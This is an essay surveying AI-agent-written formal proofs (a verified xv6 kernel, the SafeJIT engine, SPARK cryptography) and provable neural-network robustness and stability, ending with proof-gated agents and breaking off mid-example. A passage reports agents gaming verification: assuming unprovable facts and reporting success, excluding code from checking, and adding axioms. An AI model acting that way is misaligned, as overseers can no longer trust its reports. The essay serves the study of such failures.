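The kernel is xv6, the teaching system that Hyperkernel's designers simplified until a solver could handle it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies it with most of the features that Hyperkernel and seL4 left out. The kernel runs on several cores at once, with separate locks for different parts, and interrupts can arrive while kernel code is running. The disk writes directly to memory while the processors work, and the file system has to survive a power cut.

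The theorem covers the machine code, 8,725 instructions compiled from 6,657 lines of C and assembly, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It limits what may appear on the user's console. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, regardless of the order in which the cores run. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds to commands.

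The proof uses *separation logic*, which gives every piece of memory and every device an owner. Code may use only what it owns, and taking a lock gives it ownership of whatever the lock protects. The proof can therefore cover one core at a time, rather than every order in which the cores might act.

This method also exposes code that breaks the rules. Two routes through xv6 wrote characters to the serial port, one for user programs and one for kernel messages. Each checked that the port's queue had room before writing, and the agents proved each route correct on its own. But each proof required exclusive ownership of the queue, so no valid proof could combine them. The conflict revealed a real bug, because the queue could overflow if both routes ran at once. It was one of 11 bugs the project found in xv6 and its user programs.

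Apart from fixing these bugs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little. They removed a command that listed running processes, which deliberately ignored locks so that students could use it on a broken kernel. They also made the kernel handle overflow in its 32-bit process numbers. Where other code was awkward to prove, they had the agents prove it unchanged.

The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,000 of those lines, and agents wrote the rest using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The agents wrote about 190 lines for every line of xv6, ten times seL4's ratio. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, they spent little more than half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4's correctness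 proof and its tools.

But unlike the seL4 team, Kaashoek and Zeldovich haven't proved that their kernel never loops forever or that programs can't leak data to each other. They also had an existing framework for separation logic and the official formal model of RISC-V processors to build on. And they were unusually well prepared, since Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors and both had worked on verified file systems for years.

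### Repairing the proof after a change

Because the theorem is about machine code, even a small edit to xv6 can move instructions and data to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an old address then fails. Few people would want to repair these proofs after each recompilation, but the agents did it 26 times. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Those 25 repairs took 1.8% of the project's agent time in total.

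Agents seem to have removed much of the proof work behind the 1979 objection to verification, since even small changes to seL4 needed days of new proof. But most of the xv6 repairs were mechanical. The longest took 12.2 hours and followed an edit that added a check to the C code, so the agent had to change a specification as well as addresses.

Larger changes to specifications and invariants remained slow, because many files depended on them. One agent had to add the current core's number to every specification, and it kept rewriting specifications and proofs without finishing. Another had to adapt the proof of the disk cache to a more realistic model of shared memory, and made no progress for about two days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had two other agents review that agent's design. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the agent working on the disk cache completed the proof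 in about two hours.

The size of a change was a poor predictor of how much effort it took to prove, as with reply capabilities in seL4. But the difficult cases now took days instead of a person-year.

### An engine written for its proof

The JavaScript engine contains a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. The compiler makes this code fast by relying on predictions about the program's behavior. For example, if a variable has held only whole numbers so far, the compiler uses whole-number arithmetic and puts a type check in front of it. If the check later fails, the program returns to a slower interpreter. The compiler also leaves out checks that it classifies as redundant. In a browser, one wrongly omitted check can let a malicious web page corrupt memory.

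In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) describes how agents under his direction wrote such an engine and proved that it never crashes, whatever program it receives. This is only a safety property, so an engine that added numbers incorrectly could still satisfy it. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C. The proof has 485,000 lines of Lean and covers two versions, one for RISC-V and one for x86-64, the processor family in most PCs. The project took 29 days.

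The paper, which an AI agent wrote at Ebner's direction from the project's records, credits several design choices with making the proof easier.

| Design choice | What the proof can avoid |
|---|---|
| The compiler forgets the types of variables wherever one part of the code can jump to another | Combining facts from different paths |
| All failed checks within an instruction use the same exit | A separate argument for each check |
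| The engine records the structure of its intermediate code while producing it | Proving a separate program that checks this structure later |
| GCC compiles each part of the code generator separately | Redoing the other parts' proofs when one part changes |
| All RISC-V instructions have the same length | Handling instructions of different sizes |
| The engine has its own small C library and a fixed-size stack | Reasoning about the standard library and system limits |

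The choice of theorem also helped, because the proof only has to show that the generated code computes a valid value, not which value it computes. If the compiler wrongly treats something as a whole number, the result is wrong but still harmless, so the proof can ignore most facts about whole numbers.

Forgetting types at every jump would make loops slow, because the program would repeat the same checks on each pass. The RISC-V version recovers some of this speed with unverified hints. The compiler translates the function once to guess the types of its variables at the start of each loop, then again with checks of those guesses at the loop's entrance. Later passes can skip the checks if the compiler knows that the types still hold. A wrong guess only sends the program back to the interpreter, so the proof covers every possible guess, however the compiler made it. CompCert's checked optimisations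 similarly check the output of unverified code, but SafeJIT does the checking while the program runs.

Ebner compared SafeJIT's x86-64 version, which lacks these hints, with version 18 of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system. SafeJIT finished three of four short test programs sooner, but mainly because Node.js takes about 0.09 seconds to start. With start-up time subtracted, SafeJIT ran at roughly 34% of Node.js's speed on a loop of whole-number arithmetic and 77% on a program that draws a fractal. It matched Node.js on a search for prime numbers and was about twice as fast on repeated function calls.

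These estimates are rough, and the tests suit SafeJIT because they are tiny programs that exercise exactly what it optimises. The engine also supports only part of JavaScript, without exceptions or most of the standard library. Still, a verified engine can be fast enough to be worth using for simple programs.

### What the two projects can and can't tell us about design

Beside xv6, the engine designed for proof looks much cheaper.

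| | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for proof | No | Yes |
| Lines of code | 6,657 | 6,476 |
| Lines of proof, without generated files | 1.27 million | 415,000 |
| Calendar time | 102 days | 29 days |
| Researchers | 2 | 1 |
| Human prompts | 6,058 | 182 |
| Tokens written by agents | 235 million, with about 9% of sessions missing | 71 million |

(Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write.)

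Design doesn't account for the whole difference. SafeJIT runs on a single thread, while xv6's proof has to cover several cores. The theorem about xv6 specifies what certain commands print, but the one about SafeJIT only rules out crashes. Ebner also reused parts of the framework that the xv6 project had spent some of its 102 days building. The comparison shows that agents can verify a system that wasn't designed for proof, but not how much work designing for proof saves them.

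Optimisations still made proofs longer. SafeJIT's first complete version had 45 lines of proof per line of C, and the final one had 75. According to Ebner, the proof grew fastest when the agents added optimisations to the compiler. Human provers would have had a strong reason to leave these optimisations out, but each one took the agents only a few more days.

The processor also affected the length of the proof. The x86-64 compiler is simpler than the RISC-V one, but its proof is twice as long (about 101,000 lines against 51,000), partly because each x86-64 instruction does more. Choosing simpler hardware can therefore save more proof work than simplifying the program.

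### How much human work did the agents need?

Other projects from 2026 also report striking figures, in different units. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing agents for five weeks through consumer subscriptions. The agents first formalized a large body of number theory. In about the last week, they produced a verified compiler, a small program that runs several tasks at once, and the design of a RISC-V processor.

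Hickey measured his own time near the end and counted about 37 hours of work in just under five days, or more than seven and a half hours a day. The count is generous because it includes pauses of up to 20 minutes, but it is still close to a full-time job with no days off. He is also a specialist who once built a proof system as an assistant professor at Caltech, and he says his experience can't predict what other people would achieve.

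Some parts of his stack are verified less strictly than others. In the design he first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. Some links between successive forms of the design rely on SAT solvers instead of Lean. The manufacturer doesn't expect to deliver a chip until May 2027.

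Hickey also tried to measure how much verification added to the project's cost. He withdrew the ratio the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. A change that large is a reason to be wary of using a single multiplier for agent-written proof, like those for seL4.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with human labour. It describes encryption and communication software that agents at a German security company wrote in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. An automatic tool proved 49,280 conditions about the 77,700 lines of code. The proofs establish functional correctness for a few components, including one hash map that a person wrote, but for most they only rule out run-time errors such as overflows.

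Philipp estimates that agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40. He bases this on one encryption component that needed about six hours of supervision, whereas a comparable one took a junior developer about six weeks. He describes the comparison as illustrative only.

The shortest calendar times relative to the size of the task come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its agents worked for 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The company Axiom Math reported 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups. By comparison, one mathematician held a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

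But dozens of agents worked in parallel during those 11 days, so the total work was far more than 11 days' worth. The agents also used Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, with outside collaborators. It divides a proof into statements that agents can work on separately and tracks which ones depend on which.

The number of tokens that agents write is a fairer measure of effort than days. Anthropic puts the figure for Fermat's Last Theorem at about six billion, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. The same calculation gives about 190 for xv6 and 170 for SafeJIT. These counts include failed attempts and discussion, and the projects may not have counted everything in the same way. Even so, the tokens per line differ by less than a factor of three, while the proofs differ in length by a factor of about 30, so longer proofs don't seem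 to have needed many more tokens per line.

Smaller models can also do some of this work. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs for Verus. Given many attempts at each task, it proved 49% of a set of tasks from real systems at 2% of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which proved 54%. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards. People had already supplied the specification for every task, so the result applies only to writing proofs, the part of verification that has become cheap.

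### Designing the proof instead of the program

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were good at completing proofs but "not at all good" at inventing the right abstractions. When the agents worked on xv6's file system, they described every operation by its effect on the individual bytes on disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. The researchers then made the agents describe the disk in terms of files and directories, and the proofs succeeded.

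Crash recovery needed a similar intervention. xv6 first writes a group of changes to a log, so that after a power cut it can either complete them all or ignore them all. The agents tried to prove for each operation that the disk would be correct if recovery happened at that moment. The researchers told them to prove once that the log moves the disk from one complete state to the next, and then reason only about complete states. Finding a workable approach took three attempts for crash recovery and for each of two other parts of the proof.

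In these cases, people divided the proof as seL4's designers had divided the kernel, choosing boundaries that let each part ignore the details of the others. xv6 probably made this easier, since its code already separates files, directories and the log. A large system with years of patches might have no such boundaries, and nobody has yet reported a comparable proof for one.

This guidance can matter more than the number of prompts suggests. Of Ebner's 182 prompts, 68 just told the agent to carry on. But on the fifth day he remarked that the agent didn't seem to be using separation logic and was much slower than the xv6 project. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of existing proof. A less experienced supervisor might not have noticed the problem until much later.

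Agents also make it easier to improve a design, because people can attempt a proof with little effort. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure about a specification, they asked an agent to prove it, even though they expected the proof to fail. They learned what they had overlooked by seeing where the proof broke down. Each of these experiments could have taken human provers weeks.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

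Philipp's agents wrote a version of SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. SSH creates its encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, but an agent swapped the second and third. The proofs still succeeded because they only ruled out run-time errors. The opening exchange between the computers also worked, since it doesn't depend on those keys. The mistake showed up when the first encrypted message failed in a test with OpenSSH, an independent program.

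Another error was in an encryption method called FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof and the published tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake. A fuller specification could have caught both errors. But the agent also wrote most of the specifications, so it could have misread the standard the same way in both the specification and the code, and then proved that the two matched.

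Agents also sometimes avoided difficult proofs. One of Philipp's agents told the tool to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success. After he forbade this, agents began excluding code from checking instead. In the xv6 project, an agent couldn't prove a function correct because of a bug, so it changed the kernel and added an axiom to get round the problem.

Proof assistants can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so it is easy to detect when an agent avoids a proof by adding an axiom. It is harder to notice when an agent makes a specification too weak. This happened early in the xv6 project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file. Moving them into separate files made it clearer to the agents what they were allowed to change.

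The model of the environment can be wrong too. SafeJIT's agents first assumed that a processor always uses the latest version of the code in memory. Real RISC-V processors may keep old instructions in a cache until the program asks the operating system to clear it, and this request can fail. SafeJIT ignored such failures, so it could have run the wrong code. The agents had also assumed that Linux would place all memory at low addresses. Given a high enough address, the engine would have cut off part of it and used the wrong memory.

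The original proofs were valid despite both bugs, because neither bug could occur in the model of the environment. Ebner found the bugs by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, which took it only minutes. When the agents corrected the environment model, the proofs failed at the places where the engine needed repair.

The xv6 project tested its model against an emulator, a real processor board and a simulated processor. The 77 tests revealed 35 differences. Many were harmless. But the model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk could reorder them, so the agents had to revise the disk driver's proof. xv6 itself also lacked an instruction to clear old code from the cache, which the proof could reveal only after the researchers added such a cache to the model.

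The most serious of these errors was in a theorem about whether xv6's files survive a crash. The theorem assumed that the system started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it did not cover the files that were on the disk at the time of the crash. The researchers had thought that it did. Rocq accepted the agents' proof because it was valid for the theorem as stated.

An agent had recorded the problem as one of many points in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they wanted to archive the notes and asked whether all the work was complete. Agents can evidently recognise an empty theorem, but somebody has to ask them and read the answer. The project's notes ran to more than 165,000 lines by the end.

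Hickey's method might have revealed the problem sooner. His agents restate each specification in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the original implies the simpler version. An attempt to prove from the empty theorem that files saved before a crash are still there afterwards would have failed. But a person still has to think of the right restatement.

This is easiest when the theorem is short and familiar. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could use a program to confirm that its agents had proved the statement already in Mathlib. The theorem about xv6's console depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines describing the processor. Together, these are far shorter than the proof, but the project's definitions alone are more than two thirds as long as the kernel's code.

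Designers therefore still have a reason to keep a system's interface and environment simple, even if agents can prove almost any version of it. People must be able to read the theorem and compare it with what they want. Ebner could leave out a formal description of JavaScript because he asked only for a proof that the engine never crashes. Proving that it also gives the right answers would require that description, and people would have to check the description for mistakes.

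## Does the pattern hold for learned components?

People can read the verified programs described so far, even the ones AI agents wrote. But a powerful search often produces a neural network instead, which turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training process, rather than a person, sets the details of that arithmetic by adjusting thousands or millions of coefficients, called weights, until the network's answers fit a set of examples.

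Researchers can design a network for verifiability by training it so that its behaviour is easier to prove. Image-recognition networks trained this way have lost much more performance than verified software, where small systems often kept 80% to 90% of their speed. Small networks that control simple machines have done better.

### What people prove about a network

Most of this work concerns image classifiers and a property called *robustness*. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary network misclassify an image, and an attacker can search for such changes. Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let f_i(x) be the network's score for class i. The network is robust at x, within a radius ε, if

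    f_y(x′) > f_i(x′)

for every other class i and every image x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x.

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The two standard radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which let each brightness value move by up to 2 or 8 steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph has 3,072 of these values, so even the smaller radius allows up to 5^3072 images, too many to test individually.

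Researchers therefore report three figures. *Ordinary accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share it still classifies correctly after a standard set of attack programs alters the images. *Provable accuracy* is the share for which a verifier proves, within a time limit, that no allowed change produces a wrong answer. The true share of robust images lies between the last two figures.

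### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest method of proof is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network can take, one layer at a time. Consider a unit with two inputs:

    z = 2·x₁ − 3·x₂ + 1
    output = max(0, z)

The second line is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged (the unit is "on") and replaces negative ones with 0 (the unit is "off"). If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, then z = 1. If each input changes by at most ε, z changes by at most 2ε + 3ε = 5ε.

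| ε | Range of z | Range of output | State of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Always on |
| 0.3 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 | Sometimes on, sometimes off |

These ranges are exact. Errors appear when a network combines several units, because the method treats their ranges as independent even if they share an input. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give a small example with an input t between 0 and 1:

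    a = max(0, t + 2)     lies between 2 and 3
    b = max(0, 2 − t)     lies between 1 and 2
    a + b                 lies between 3 and 5, according to the intervals

Both units are always on, so a + b = (t + 2) + (2 − t) = 4 for every t. It is therefore true that a + b is greater than 3.5, but interval bounds can't prove it. In a deep network, the error in these bounds grows rapidly from layer to layer.

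An exact verifier can detect that the two t's cancel, but it has to consider two cases for every *unstable* unit, meaning a unit that may be on or off within the radius. With k unstable units, there are up to 2^k combinations. Modern verifiers use better bounds to rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard and the worst cases still take exponentially long. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

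### Training a network for proof

Xiao and colleagues were early advocates of training networks with verification in mind, which they call "co-design". They first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and resist attacks. With an hour per image, their verifier proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images. They then trained a version with most of the unimportant weights set to zero, and the verifier proved robustness for 89% of all the test images with a limit of two minutes each. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

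Next, they discouraged unstable units. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on z for a unit, they added this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

    −tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable and u·l is positive, so the penalty is low. For the unit in the table above, the penalty is about −0.94 at ε = 0.1 and 0.24 at ε = 0.3. Training lowers the penalty, so it tends to move units away from the point where they switch on or off.

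On handwritten digits, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised provable accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3%, mainly because the verifier finished in time on more images. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, and accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%.

Most later methods put the provable bound itself into the training objective. Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The worst loss within the radius is too hard to calculate, but two easier quantities enclose it:

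    loss under the attack found ≤ worst possible loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compare several ways to use these limits. One of the most effective minimises a weighted average:

    (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds)

With α = 0, this is *adversarial training*, which produces networks that are hard to attack but hard to prove anything about. A larger α usually makes proofs easier and the network less accurate. Oddly, crude interval bounds work better in training than more precise ones, probably because precise bounds make the objective less smooth and so harder to minimise. Researchers still use a much more precise verifier after training.

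Another approach restricts the network's architecture. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced *SortNet*, one of a family of networks in which no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. If each input can change by at most ε, the correct class's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so the answer cannot change if the correct class leads by more than 2ε.

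### The price on CIFAR-10

The table below gives some of the best current figures. All the networks except SortNet share the same small seven-layer architecture.

| Radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 91.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | For proof, with a teacher | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
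| 2/255 | For proof, older method retuned | 82.0% | Not reported | 64.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | For proof, with a teacher | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | Not reported | 40.4% |

The figures for standard and adversarial training come from Mao and colleagues. The rows "with a teacher" come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), who trained one network adversarially, then trained a second to imitate its answers while keeping the interval bounds tight. The retuned network comes from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), who searched more thoroughly for good training settings.

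Even on unaltered photographs, the networks trained for proof make many more mistakes than the network with standard training, which gets 8.7% wrong. The networks trained with a teacher get 20.8% wrong at the smaller radius, more than twice as many, and 46.3% wrong at the larger one, more than five times as many. By contrast, a verified kernel that keeps 80% of its speed still gives the right answers, but more slowly.

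The adversarially trained networks have a very large provability gap. Attacks fail on 72.4% of the images at the smaller radius, so many of those images are probably robust, but the verifier proved none of the first ten robust with 1,000 seconds for each. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) proved 1.2% of 500 images robust on a similar network.

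The published figures are also inflated. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images, and they did the same to make their figures comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were worse, and they concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.

They also found that progress at larger radii has stalled. A 2018 network that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison had a provable accuracy of 35.2%, although at a slightly smaller radius and on only 500 images. Eight years later, Melis and colleagues reached 35.8%, their best result for a network with ReLUs at 8/255. SortNet's higher figure dates from 2022.

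Proofs also take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks from one training method at 2/255 and 1,585 hours verifying those from another. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked best. De Palma acknowledges that this kind of verification is too slow to check each new input in real time.

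### How much of the loss comes from provability?

Because the seven-layer networks share an architecture, we can roughly divide their loss of ordinary accuracy into two parts. The drop from standard to adversarial training comes from making the networks robust, and the further drop from adversarial training to training for proof comes from making that robustness provable.

| Loss of ordinary accuracy, in percentage points | 2/255 | 8/255 |
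|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2.6 | 12.3 |
| Provability | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Provability's share of the total | 78% | 67% |

With the retuned network, 72% of the loss at the smaller radius comes from making the network provable. So about two thirds to three quarters of the loss is due to provability rather than robustness.

Larger networks lose less accuracy when they are trained to be robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same architecture and found losses of 4.8 to 7.8 points at 8/255, compared with 12.3 for the seven-layer network. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, a much larger network that also trained on 300 million synthetic images, has 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack at that radius. The best provable accuracy is 33 points lower. Size and extra data explain some of that difference, but current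 proof methods haven't produced comparable results at that scale.

Better verifiers could help adversarially trained networks much more than networks already trained for proof. For adversarially trained networks, a verifier that could quickly settle every image might raise provable accuracy at the smaller radius from almost nothing to as much as 72.4%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the proof-trained network of Melis and colleagues has a provable accuracy only 0.9 points below its accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.9 points. More proof work could recover some of the speed lost in seL4 and CompCert, but in networks trained for proof, most of the loss happens during training, and more work on proofs about the finished network can't undo it.

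The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, the network of Melis and colleagues has 99.3% ordinary and 98.5% provable accuracy, while a standard one has 99.5% ordinary accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, theirs has 40.1% ordinary accuracy and only 28.2% provable accuracy at a radius of 1/255, while a standard one has 48.0% ordinary accuracy.

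### A controller small enough to prove

Robustness is an awkward property to prove because a photograph has thousands of inputs. A network that controls a machine may have only a few. Its designers often want to prove stability, which means that the machine returns to a target state after a disturbance. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl:

    V = 0 at the target
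    V > 0 everywhere else
    V keeps falling as the machine moves, until it reaches the target

Suppose these conditions hold at every state where V is at most c, and these states form a closed, bounded region. A machine that starts in this region can never leave, because V would have to rise above c. The machine also ends up at the target. A single proof therefore covers infinitely many starting states and unlimited time.

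*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies this to a network that keeps an iron ball levitating at a chosen height. Three numbers describe the system's state. The dReal solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a chosen region. Close to the target, where the Lyapunov function V is nearly flat, the proof relies on a separate test of a linear approximation. Numerical calculations indicate that the controller also works from states outside the guaranteed region, so a provability gap remains, although the proof covers a useful part of the behaviour.

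The structure of the network can make such a proof easier. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), a second network represents V, and its architecture guarantees that V is positive everywhere except at the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. In the paper's experiments, designing for verifiability in this way led to larger proved regions.

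The method is still hard to extend to larger systems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that several earlier projects only tested sampled states, which guarantees nothing about the states in between. Its own main check excludes a small region around the target. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark whose drone controller is a shallow network with a simple quadratic V. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark that replaces the drone's equations of motion with another small network, so a proof applies to the real drone only if that network imitates its motion closely enough.

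### What differs from seL4 and CompCert

seL4's team could state useful invariants, such as that every thread queued to run is able to run, because programmers had built each part of the kernel for a purpose. Nobody gave the individual units of a trained network a purpose. Verifiers mostly have to work with ranges of numbers, which they calculate afresh for every image.

Training for proof partly makes up for this by simplifying the network. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable units after training with interval bounds as after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, none of the methods for proof kept more units active at the larger radius, where the network probably needs them most. That may be one reason accuracy falls so far.

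The specification is also much weaker than seL4's, which describes what every request to the kernel should do. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. A network that answered "cat" to every image would be perfectly consistent, because no change could alter its answer, but it would be right about only the 10% of CIFAR-10 test images that show cats. Researchers can rule out such a network only because people have labelled the test images. For a new, unlabelled photograph, a verifier can prove that small changes don't affect the answer, but not that the answer is right. De Palma adds that a proof for one kind of change doesn't generally protect against other kinds, or against the same changes to images very unlike those in training.

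CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, while a robustness proof covers one photograph and its close variants. Stability proofs are closer to CompCert's theorem, because they cover a whole region of states and the designers can define the target exactly. But the Lyapunov conditions alone don't show that the ball reaches its target quickly or without wasting energy.

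## What follows for an agent that may act only on proof?

A proposer that knows it must supply proofs can search from the start among plans it expects to be able to prove, much as Hyperkernel's designers chose requests that a solver could check. Engineering results suggest that such plans could be nearly as good as unrestricted ones. Small verified systems have often run at 80% to 90% of the speed of strong unverified rivals, and AI agents have greatly reduced the effort that proof takes. On this hopeful view, an agent that may act only on proof would lose little of its usefulness.

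### Three plans at three prices

The agent's loss depends on each plan's value and the cost of proving that plan acceptable. Suppose the agent can choose among three plans, with values and proof costs measured in the same units.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| Cost of proof | 400 | 30 | 5 |
| Net value at full price | −300 | 62 | 83 |
| Net value if proof costs a tenth as much | 60 | 89 | 87.5 |
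| Net value if proof costs a hundredth as much | 96 | 91.7 | 87.95 |

Plan C is the best choice when proofs are at full price, plan B when they are at a tenth of that price, and plan A when they are at a hundredth. An agent without a gate would carry out plan A and get 100. The proof-gated agent gets less because it has to pay for a proof and may also choose a worse plan.

| Price of proof | Plan chosen | Value given up | Proof paid for | Total loss |
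|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | C | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| A tenth | B | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| A hundredth | A | 0 | 4 | 4 |

As proofs take fewer resources, the provability gap, which is the value the agent gives up by acting only on proof, falls from 12 to zero. The total resources used for proof hardly change, because the agent attempts harder proofs. Similarly, SafeJIT's agents added optimisations that human provers would probably have left out.

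The agent does best to redesign its plan to be easy to prove when proof takes a lot of resources, and to prove the best plan as it stands when proof takes few, as AI agents did with xv6. The switch can be abrupt. In this example, plan B overtakes plan C when a given proof takes less than 16% of the resources it originally took, but plan A doesn't overtake plan B until that figure falls below about 2.2%. Between those two thresholds, easier proof saves some resources but doesn't lead to a better plan.

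The example assumes that the agent knows how many units each proof will take, which nobody can yet predict reliably. If it uses 20 units on a failed attempt to prove plan A and then proves plan B with a tenth of the full number of units, it ends up with 69 instead of 89. It could also take its default action, which needs no proof. A default worth 85 would beat all three plans if their proofs took the full number of units.

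Some work may not shrink as proving gets easier, such as people checking that a specification describes what they want. Suppose this check takes 10 units of effort for plan A and 1 for each of the others. Even if proving took a hundredth of the original effort, plan A would be worth 86 and plan B 90.7, so a simpler plan can remain the better choice when proving takes almost no effort.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the harm that the gate prevents. Suppose plan A without a gate could cause a disaster with a loss of 10,000. A gate that removes the whole risk is then worth a loss of 17 if the chance of disaster is above 0.17%, and a loss of 4 if it is above 0.04%. If the gate removes only half the risk, because its specification or its model of the world is partly wrong, both thresholds double.

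### Claims about the world and about value

The comparison with engineering is weakest in what the agent has to prove. seL4's team could agree on what each request to the kernel should do, and nearly everything in the specification was inside the machine. An agent that manages a power grid might have to prove that switching off a line is better than leaving it on. That depends on the weather, on how much electricity people will use, and on how much worse it is to cut off a hospital than a factory. Somebody has to decide the last of these and put the answer in the specification, because a proof can't settle it.

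For the other questions, the agent needs a *world model*, a program that predicts the consequences of actions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveyed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe to use. Errors can enter when a system observes, remembers, predicts, evaluates, acts or learns from the results, and they can persist through later updates.

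Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple estimate of how such errors build up. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the agent has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

    (1 − ε)^n

| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
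| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

These are minimum figures, since a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. But raising them requires a better model rather than a better proof.

An untrusted proposer makes this problem worse, because a search for provable plans is also a search for gaps in the specification. The careless specification discussed earlier accepted |a| + |b| as the larger of two numbers. A powerful proposer could find plans that meet its specification in the same unwanted way, and some might be very easy to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, known as Goodhart's law. A measure of harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system searches for plans that score well on it.

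### One proof per action or one for a whole policy

Engineers prove a kernel correct and then use it for years, while an agent has to choose new actions all the time. It can spread the cost of proof in the same way by proving a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in every situation that meets certain conditions. Let P be the cost of proving the policy, N the number of actions it covers, c the cost of checking the conditions before each action, and p the cost of proving one action separately. The policy is cheaper if

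    P/N + c < p

Suppose that P = 10,000, c = 1 and p = 5.

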